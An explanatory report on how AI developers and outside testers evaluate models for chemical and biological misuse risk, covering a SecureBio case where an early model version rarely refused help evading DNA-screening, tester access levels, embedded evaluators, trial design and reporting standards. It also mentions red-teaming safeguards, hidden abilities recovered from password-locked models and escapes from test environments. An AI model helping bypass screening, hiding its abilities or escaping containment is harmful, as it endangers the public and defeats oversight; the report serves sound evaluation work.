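SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. OpenAI supplied several versions of the model, including one with all safeguards on, one with the external biology filters off, and one that never refused. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance, but it chose its own methods.

Four days later, on October 30, SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings. These included the 2.1% refusal rate, measured with the filters off, on requests for help getting past DNA suppliers' screening. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, and so did the updated version that OpenAI provided on November 6. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published a summary on December 2.

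An ordinary user probably couldn't have exploited the fault directly, because the versions with full safeguards refused these requests throughout. But the model's own refusals are a second line of defence if someone gets past the filters, or if OpenAI turns the filters off for a vetted customer whose account is later stolen. In the early version, those refusals had almost disappeared for this task.

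The case shows that an outside tester can find a serious fault in time for the developer to fix it, but that this depends heavily on what the developer provides. If SecureBio had received only the version with every safeguard on, it would have seen a 100% refusal rate and had no reason to suspect a problem. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have found the fault itself, or whether it would have postponed the release if the repair had taken a month.

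The second result is also weaker evidence than the first. Once SecureBio had reported the fault, OpenAI knew what kind of request the model was failing to refuse. The updated model might have become more careful about dangerous biology in general, or it might only have learned to refuse requests like the ones in this test, and either change would produce a perfect score.

A tester could distinguish the two by using new requests that the developer hasn't seen, on different dangerous tasks. OpenAI does something similar in its fixed set of jailbreaks, where half the prompts come from an automated attacker it didn't use in training. The tester also needs some harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get full marks.

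SecureBio has a broader test called BioTIER that includes both kinds of request. GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's own test scored the model's answers as 99.8% safe on severe biology requests and 97.0% safe on dual-use ones, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful uses. The two organisations used different requests and different scoring, so both results could be right, but someone who saw only OpenAI's would have had a more favourable view of the model's safety.

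### How much access do outside testers need?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, covering what testers can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": send requests and read the answers | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
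| AL2 | "Grey-box": also see some of the model's internal activity and train it on the tester's own data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of the developer's tests | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | "White-box": see and change all of the model's internal activity | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

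A tester can learn a lot without seeing inside the model. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only versions and the ability to turn off filters as black-box access, and SecureBio needed only that level of access to find the fault it identified. Grey-box and white-box access are more useful for finding abilities that ordinary requests don't bring out, because they allow further training like that which recovered hidden abilities in the password-locked models.

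More information helps with a different problem, checking the developer's choices. A tester who reads the full internal reports can see whether the developer left out an alarming run or tested only a version that refused. At the other extreme, OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but METR couldn't use it to check how OpenAI had obtained those results.

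Giving testers deeper access creates risks. A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its design, which are trade secrets. Testers could also accidentally leak a way around the safeguards, or deliberately use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and having testers work through a controlled connection or on site.

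Testers also need time. The EU's Code of Practice says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it still had only 15 weekdays from getting access to delivering its final report, and a week with the updated versions. In a few days, testers can run the tests they already have and catch obvious faults, but they seldom have time to design a new test or find out whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a problem with their own tools.

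Even with a longer testing period, the developer may keep changing the model, so a tester could spend 20 days on a version that differs from the one people eventually use. SecureBio partly avoided this problem by testing updated launch candidates, but that left less time to examine them.

### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. The argument is mostly about models that act on their own, but an embedded evaluator could also see many of the choices that affect a misuse evaluation, such as which tests the developer dropped and when it set a threshold.

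Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like" access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

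OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ from one agreement to another. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements, and the table compares these two with METR's at Anthropic.

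| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models try to undermine human control | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
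| What the assessor can still tell the public | Whether findings depended significantly on removed evidence | How the removals affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

A developer's right to remove information can greatly limit what readers learn from an outside assessment. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe much of what was missing. That is far better than an undisclosed omission, but readers can't check the evidence themselves and have to trust METR's judgement. The assessment concerned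 how much AI speeds up AI research, but the same problem could arise with a misuse evaluation, where the most informative evidence may also be useful to an attacker.

Critics argue that OpenAI has given its assessors much less than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee-like access", but Transluce says that phrase does not describe its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects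 to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on conversation are a serious weakness for checking the developer's choices. Testers may be able to see from official records which tests the company ran, but they are more likely to learn from an employee why it abandoned one. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees reveal only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

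Independence also depends on money and on who controls access. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves its staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Even an unpaid assessor may hesitate to offend a company that decides whether to invite it back. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

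The companies also want time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside testing, which include such a delay. The delay is sensible when a report could help attackers, but the public may then hear about a fault only after the developer has released the model, as happened with SecureBio's findings.

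So far, OpenAI's embedded assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They don't directly check whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so the company still relies on outside testers such as SecureBio and Irregular to assess misuse. Such work could also be organised like METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed several companies' most capable internal models at the same time, in an exercise meant to be repeated at regular intervals. A fixed schedule removes the pressure of a release date, but it could miss a model released between two assessments.

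### Voluntary government testing

A government doesn't depend on a developer for income, although it may still need the developer's permission to test. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing the most advanced American models before wide release, to see whether they can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order signed on June 2 had required the framework.

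Taking part in the framework is voluntary. A company that expects a bad result can stay away, so the models the government tests may come disproportionately from developers who are already careful. Good results from those developers would reveal little about the companies that declined. The framework also covers only cyberattacks, so a developer could cooperate fully and still make all the decisions about its biology and manipulation tests alone.

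## How should a misuse evaluation be designed?

The best starting point is the decision the evaluation will inform. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation and security, advises testers with limited resources to work out what that decision is, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. If a developer would apply the same safeguards regardless of the score, it could spend the money on a different test.

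The tester can then make the remaining choices in order: name the harm and the person who would cause it, find the step that the model might make easier, choose a safe task to represent that step, pick a comparison, and set the decision rule. Testing starts only after that, first without safeguards and then with them. A tester who starts with a convenient test and then looks for a threat to match may measure a skill that attackers already have.

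### The published guidance

Most of the detailed guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) (NIST AI 800-1) is the fullest guidance for developers. NIST, the US standards agency that the institute belonged to, released this second draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first. The institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page lists it as a draft, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

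NIST has since turned to narrower subjects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until March 2026. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment until February 22. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that US agencies now use for advanced AI.)

Government institutes from nine countries and the EU also cooperate on testing methods. They completed their first joint guidance in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The documents are for different readers and cover different kinds of test:

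| Source | Main audience | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Developers | The whole process from threat to release, including human trials and red-teaming |
| International Network | Outside evaluators | Existing automated tests; excludes human trials, red-teaming, building new tests and interpreting results |
| *ABC-Bench* | People who build tests | Automated tests of agents in biology |
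| Vaccaro and colleagues | Researchers, developers, funders and regulators | Human uplift trials |
| Barnett and Thiergart | Regulators | The assumptions behind a claim of safety |

*ABC-Bench* sets out seven principles for test design. Tests should measure skills that could help someone cause serious harm, without spreading dangerous information. They should treat models as agents with tools, cover a range of skills, and match the steps on a path to harm. They should also have objective, repeatable scoring, be quick to run in large numbers, and include precisely described human results for comparison.

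The benchmark meets some of these principles better than others. Its three tasks cover only part of a path to harm, and 9 to 13 experts provided the human results for each task. The experts worked without AI for at most five hours, so the finding that models beat the typical expert applies only under those conditions.

### Find the person and the obstacle

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to write their threat models, which it calls "threat profiles", before they train a model. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a government would use newly found software flaws differently.

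For biological and chemical weapons, the draft suggests three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can compare these attackers by their laboratory experience, time, access to materials and skill with AI models.

Next, the designer should find a step at which this kind of person usually fails today. Suppose a project has two steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing the first and a 10% chance of completing the second. Their chance of finishing is 9%. A model that raises the first chance to 100% and a model that raises the second to 20% would each show a ten-point improvement in a test of only the step it helps with. But the first model raises the chance of finishing only to 10%, while the second doubles it to 18%.

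### Choose a safe task and justify it

The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes five ways a test task can relate to the harmful one. The examples in the table come from evaluations described earlier, except for the one on similar skills.

| Relationship to the harmful task | Example | What a model's failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Attacking real, current software under supervision | It probably can't do the harmful task under the same conditions |
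| Safe version | Producing a harmless virus | The same, if the safe version needs the same skills |
| One step | Working out why an experiment failed | It probably can't complete the whole task alone |
| Similar skills | Assisting with ordinary laboratory research | Little, unless the skills are very close |
| Easier task | Predicting the effect of one small change to a protein | The harder task is probably beyond it |

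A model's failure at one step is less reassuring if a person is working with it, because someone who can already do that step may only need the model for another one.

Under Barnett and Thiergart's stricter test for a proxy task, a model's failure supports a claim of safety only if nobody could cause the harm with a model that fails the task. If there is another way to cause the harm, the failure may be very weak evidence.

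Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether a proxy predicts results on similar tasks, but they give two different standards for a good enough prediction. In the main text, they call for an R² above 0.25, which means the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in the other results. In the appendix, they recommend a correlation of at least 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of only about 0.06. Even the higher standard leaves up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained, so a proxy that meets it could still be badly wrong about a particular model.

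The tester also has to decide how to score the task, and guidance on this differs. *ABC-Bench* favours software that checks what an agent produces over human or AI graders. The International Network warns that automation can lead testers to focus on skills that are easy for a machine to score. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

*ABC-Bench*'s experiment with a laboratory robot supports the warning. OpenAI's o4-mini did better in the real laboratory than in simulation, probably because it hadn't always checked its work thoroughly there. In the laboratory, a person showed it each error message until its code ran, and the robot then assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The automated score was easy to reproduce, but it understated what the model could do with a person relaying the errors.

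### Declare the assumptions

Every choice so far depends on assumptions that a score can't confirm. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to publish and justify these assumptions. For an existing model, the developer has to assume that testers have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model which fails the proxy task would also fail the harmful one, and that testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three for misuse, but only if the developers understand the threats as well as the attackers do. This would be especially hard if the attacker were a state.

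Predictions about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for regular tests to catch them before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently justify this assumption, because researchers can't predict how long the gap between the warning signs and the ability will be, or whether there will be one.

Publishing a list of an evaluation's assumptions could help reviewers challenge its conclusions. For example, a model's poor predictions in OpenAI's protein tests are reassuring only if a weapon designer couldn't make up for them by testing more candidates. If OpenAI listed that assumption and a reviewer challenged it, OpenAI would have to defend it or limit its conclusion to people without a large laboratory.

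Barnett and Thiergart would have outside experts review developers' justifications for their assumptions, and would halt development of high-risk systems if the experts found those justifications inadequate. This rule is very demanding, because Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that developers can't yet justify many of the assumptions. It could halt a project even if every test result was reassuring. Their more modest proposal is easier to accept: a developer that can't justify its assumptions should still run the tests, but shouldn't use the results to argue that the model is safe.

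### Pick the comparison

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions for an uplift trial: people with existing tools, people who also have the AI, and the AI working alone. Comparing the last two shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the AI's answer.

Testers can express uplift as a ratio, U, by dividing performance with AI by performance without it. If 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, U is 3. The ratio makes it easy to compare different tasks, but U is also 3 if success rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, so testers need to look at the two rates as well.

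If nobody succeeds without AI but someone succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial the result could easily be due to chance. If each person has a 5% chance of success without AI, there is a 66% chance that nobody in a group of eight will succeed.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute counts existing AI models among the tools an attacker already has. Comparison with a control group that has the best available model therefore measures how much this release would add to an attacker's abilities. Comparison with a group that has only internet search measures how much AI as a whole has added. A trial with the budget for both groups can measure both effects. Comparing only with the previous model would miss uplift that builds up over many releases.

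### Recruit enough people

The number of people a trial needs depends on how often they succeed and on the smallest difference that would matter. For two groups of equal size, an approximate formula is:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of a is 1.96 for a two-sided error rate of 5%, which means that if AI made no difference, the trial would wrongly show one 5% of the time. The value of b depends on the trial's statistical power, or its chance of detecting a real difference. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.64 for 95%.

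Detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% with 80% power requires about 430 people per group (7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025).

| Success without AI → with AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% → 10% | 430 | 715 |
| 5% → 25% | 46 | 76 |
| 30% → 50% | 90 | 150 |
| 30% → 60% | 39 | 65 |

The Boston laboratory trial had about 76 people per group. If AI had doubled a success rate of 5%, a trial of that size would have had only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. In a trial with 20 people per group and the same doubling, the AI group would have no more successes than the other group about 39% of the time.

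Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in the success rate as an example of the smallest effect that might be a safety concern. If 5% of people succeeded without AI, a trial with 76 people per group would detect that increase with the 95% power they ask for, but it would miss a doubling about four times in five. Their review of published trials includes one with only eight people per group and another with ten. Trials that grade work on a scale can use fewer participants than trials that count successes, but these groups are too small to rule out much.

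Testers can use fewer people if they choose a task at which some people already succeed. AI doubles the success rate in both the first and last rows of the table, but a trial starting from 30% needs only about a tenth as many people. But an easier task may be less like the harmful one. Testers can also measure how many steps each person completes, as the Boston researchers did, because people who fail at the whole task may still differ in how far they get.

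### Fix the rule, then test

The tester should preregister the evaluation, which means writing down the threshold, the method of analysis and the grounds for excluding a result before seeing any data. The International Network describes a version in which evaluators approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes arrange independent reviews and keep the plans in a secure registry, since some would be too sensitive to publish. A dated plan would also show whether a developer had set its threshold before seeing the score.

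A fixed plan still has to let testers adjust prompts, but picking the prompt with the highest score can overstate the model's ability. If a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly, the best prompt will score about 63% by luck.

To avoid this, the International Network recommends splitting the questions into separate sets: two to five for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. Using fewer questions for the final score makes it less precise. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, so this split would leave 31 to 47 for the final score, with a margin of error of roughly 14 to 18 percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and for a test this small, it might be better to adjust the prompts on questions from elsewhere.

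The capability evaluation comes before the safeguard evaluation because it shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. A few jailbreaks may not matter if the model can do little harm without safeguards, but if it could do a great deal, the release depends on the safeguards and they need a much harder test.

Draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving the red team expertise, time and resources comparable to those of the attacker in the threat profile. If that isn't possible, the developer can compensate by giving the team more access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. The team's task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm, so that if the team fails, that is evidence that attackers would fail too. The draft also suggests leaving a margin of safety for what attackers will learn after release, with a larger margin if the harm would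 be more severe or the evidence is less certain.

### A harmless example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps people without repair experience fix an unfamiliar machine. The tester builds a battery-powered toy that sorts marbles by colour. No manual exists, so the model can't have seen one in training. Every copy has the same four faults: a slipped belt, a gate fitted backwards, a dirty light sensor and a loose wire.

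The evaluation tests the claim that novices with the model are more likely to repair the sorter within two hours than novices with existing tools. Before recruiting anyone, the tester and the developer agree that an increase of 20 percentage points in the repair rate would be large enough to matter.

*The groups.* The tester randomly assigns 150 people to use the internet and a diagram of the parts, and another 150 to use these and the model. A pilot suggests that about 30% will succeed without the model, so groups of this size give a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. Another 50 people can telephone an experienced repairer. If the repairer's advice doesn't help, the task probably depends on something other than advice, and a poor result for the model would mean little. The model also tries to identify the faults by itself, using the diagram and a set of photographs.

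A repair counts as a success if the machine puts at least 48 of 50 marbles in the right tray. The tester doesn't know which group each participant was in, and also records which of the four faults they fixed.

As controls, the tester gives all participants the same tools and time, and a short lesson in using AI before assigning them to groups. The tester also blocks other chatbots and keeps participants from discussing the faults with people who haven't taken part yet.

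The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the internet group and the model group and compares it with the 20-point threshold.

| Success with internet | Success with model | Difference (95% interval) | What the result would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 2 points (−8 to 12) | Concluding that the model adds less than 20 points for these novices on this task |
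| 30% | 42% | 12 points (1 to 23) | Saying that the model helps, but not that it is below the threshold; the developer applies safeguards until a larger trial settles the question |
| 30% | 62% | 32 points (21 to 43) | Treating the model as above the threshold |

The two-point difference would be reassuring only if the people who phoned the repairer clearly did better than the internet group. If the model on its own identified all four faults from the photographs but didn't help novices, the novices may have described the machine badly or been unable to carry out the repair. The model might help them much more if it could watch through a camera, so the tester would need to repeat the trial if the developer added that feature.

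None of these results would show how much the model helps a trained technician, or a novice who has a month instead of two hours. To make a claim about repairs in general, the tester would have to repeat the trial with several different machines.

The developer can also use the sorter to rehearse a safeguard evaluation. It makes a test version of the model that treats repairing the sorter as a forbidden subject, and gives a red team a week to get repair instructions from it. The tester then gives the instructions to a new group of novices and sees whether they can repair the sorter. The tester also asks the model about other toys, because safeguards that blocked those harmless questions would be too broad.

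### Combine tests that fail in different ways

Several reassuring test results are much stronger evidence if the tests don't share a weakness. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each test's misses have a common cause, such as the model refusing to cooperate in all three, the chance that they all miss it is about 10%. A fourth test with the same weakness would hardly reduce that chance.

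OpenAI's four tests for High biological ability all use written questions about laboratory work, so the same mistake could affect all of them. A smaller but more varied set, with a question test, an expert red-teaming exercise and a human trial, would probably be more informative.

Testers should also avoid averaging results that measure different things. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 commercial models separately on their knowledge of chemical and biological hazards, their resistance to repeated attempts to get dangerous help, and how usable their answers were when they complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and highly resistant models did not necessarily give less useful answers when they complied. A single average would hide these differences, so *FUSE* reports a profile for each model.

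Evaluators should also decide in advance how to combine results. If any one alarming result triggers deeper study, four independent tests with a 10% false alarm rate each will trigger it for a harmless model about 34% of the time. That rate may be acceptable if the only consequence is more testing. The rule would be a poor basis for blocking a release, because a developer that ran more tests would block more harmless models.

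### When to test again

A result applies to a particular model, with particular tools and safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends testing a model's abilities during training, after training, and once it is part of a product. It also advises developers to consider new red-teaming when they add safeguards, and to update their risk estimates when conditions outside the company change. Together with the cases described earlier, this suggests the following schedule:

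| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, through further training | Automated capability tests and tests of refusals |
| Its tools, or how long it can work | Capability tests under the new conditions |
| Its safeguards | Red-teaming with requests the developer hasn't seen, and a check on harmless requests |
| Who can use it, or whether the weights are public | The threat profile, then any tests that no longer fit it |
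| The outside world, such as a new public jailbreak or cheaper computing | The risk estimate, and any test whose assumptions no longer hold |

Further training can unintentionally change a model's safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused one kind of dangerous request that earlier pre-release models had refused every time. A developer that retested only the model's abilities would have missed this.

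Developers can't repeat a large human trial for every update. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift relates to scores on automated tests, then using each new version's scores to forecast its uplift. The developer would run another human trial as a spot check, or if the forecast crossed a threshold set in advance. This is sensible in principle, but their review found only a handful of published trials, with different tasks and measures, which isn't enough data for a reliable forecast. For now, a safer approach is to repeat human trials at regular intervals, and sooner if a model gains a new kind of ability.

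### Cost, speed and containment

Both INESIA and the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. This saves money, but the later tests can't catch dangerous models that the cheap test has missed. If the cheap test catches 70% of dangerous models and a later trial catches 95% of those, the two together catch only about 67%. The developer should therefore set a low threshold for the cheap test and accept more false alarms.

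The guidance differs on whether an inexpensive test can end an evaluation. The US draft allows developers to use one as an indication that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart would allow this only if the developer first justified the assumption that a dangerous model would pass the test. Their condition seems right for any test that can stop further study, because if the test misses a dangerous ability, no later result will reveal the mistake before release.

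Containment can also conflict with realism. After the summer's escapes from test environments, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends checking and strengthening containment before restarting agents after an incident. If that means cutting off the internet, the model's score may fall.

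Testers can estimate how much the restrictions matter without lifting them for the dangerous test. They could give the model harmless tasks that need similar tools, such as repairing a faulty program, both with and without the restrictions. If internet access raises success on those tasks from 40% to 60%, a model that scores just below the threshold on the contained test might cross it with internet access. The gap may differ on the dangerous task, so testers can't just add 20 points to the contained score. They could instead treat a score near the threshold as a crossing, or give the model a saved copy of the websites it is most likely to need.

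## What should developers report, and what can they withhold?

People outside a company can judge an evaluation only from what the developer tells them. Developers often publish a score and a conclusion but leave out details that could change how readers interpret the score. They have good reasons to withhold some of these details, since publishing them could help an attacker or spoil the test.

### What a bare score leaves out

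Suppose a company announces that its new model, Heron, scored 41% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, below the company's threshold of 50%. The table gives a fuller report of the same test. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A person with little laboratory experience, working alone, who gets stuck when an experiment fails |
| Test | 200 short-answer questions about failed experiments, with one sample question |
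| Version | The release candidate of March 3, identical to the released model |
| Elicitation | Five prompts, compared on 40 separate questions; web search; one attempt per question; no further training |
| Helpful-only version | 94 of 200 correct, or 47% (95% interval 40% to 54%) |
| Ordinary version, filters off | 82 correct and 30 refusals: 41% if refusals count as wrong, 48% without them |
| All safeguards on | The model or its filters stopped 150 of the 200 questions; a separate report covers jailbreaks |
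| Baseline | 20 scientists with PhDs and internet access averaged 38% |
| Threshold | 50%, fixed on January 12, before testing began |
| Known fault | Experts rechecked 50 of the 106 helpful-only answers that an AI grader had marked wrong, and found that 3 were right |
| Conclusion | The company can't rule out that Heron is above the threshold, so it applies the stronger safeguards |
| What would change the conclusion | A corrected test on which the whole interval fell below 50% |
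| Withheld | The other 199 questions and the exact prompts; a government institute read them and confirmed that the descriptions are accurate |

The announced 41% was accurate, but the announcement didn't say that this score counted every refusal as a wrong answer. It also left out that Heron beat the average scientist, and that the helpful-only version scored higher, with a margin of error that extends past the threshold. Nor did it mention the recheck, which found that the grader was wrong about 6% of the answers it rejected. If that rate holds for all the rejected answers, the true score is about 50%.

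The threat model and the test description matter as much as the numbers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, recommends stating why an evaluation exists, which risk it addresses and which contexts its results apply to. For instance, readers can learn little from Heron's result about a trained team with its own laboratory. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the tester's other choices were appropriate.

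### The STREAM standard

Several groups have turned this kind of information into checklists. The most detailed one for misuse evaluations is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which has 28 criteria in six categories. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop it.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
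|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, which results would suggest or rule out danger, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, how the grading works and how far graders agree |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version, which safeguards were on, and the techniques used to get the best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs and results under other conditions |
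| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they performed, or why a human comparison wasn't possible |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have overturned it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. If people grade the answers, for example, the developer doesn't need to describe an AI grader.

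STREAM covers automated question tests in chemistry and biology and gives only preliminary guidance on human uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues think it could easily extend to subjects such as cybersecurity. Because STREAM assesses only the reporting, a developer could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test, although readers would then have a good chance of spotting the flaws.

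### What three system cards disclosed

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compares the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. It covers these cards partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. Two researchers independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

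Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria, apparently by treating the alternatives as one. At least one card fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No card met the remaining seven.

Reporting on most individual tests was much worse than this combined result suggests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The companies could therefore improve a lot just by copying one another. For example, Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology test, which the other two didn't, but left out the human scores that they included.

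Google DeepMind made its results harder to interpret by leaving out human scores. Its model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of that test.

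The format of a test can matter just as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio later tested the two models on a harder version that required selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1, an improvement the easier format had hidden. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it. But a warning that the easier format might be close to saturation would have helped readers.

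None of the three cards included a sample question, fully described elicitation, or specified what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic described one private test only as 33 questions about biological weapons, including specific steps towards making one, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or solve problems.

These findings are more than a year old, and all three cards came out before STREAM did. OpenAI's more recent card for GPT-6 Astra discloses how many questions its biology tests contain, where their thresholds come from, how refusals affect the scores, and faults such as the clue in the protein-binding test. It still omits the date when OpenAI set its new biology thresholds. This suggests that reporting has improved in some respects, but measuring the overall change would require checking newer cards against all of STREAM's criteria.

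### Results before and after safeguards

One of STREAM's criteria is that developers report which safeguards were on during a test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, arguing that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. Either result can be misleading by itself.

| | The model reliably refuses | The model often complies |
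|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even with published weights | May still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe on the developer's own servers, with restrictions; unsafe to publish the weights | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

If a developer reports only strong refusals, its model could belong in either row of the left column, and the two rows call for opposite decisions about publishing the weights. A model's place in the table also depends on the quality of the tests. Poor elicitation could put a dangerous model in the top row, and a weak red team could put a model with poor safeguards in the left column.

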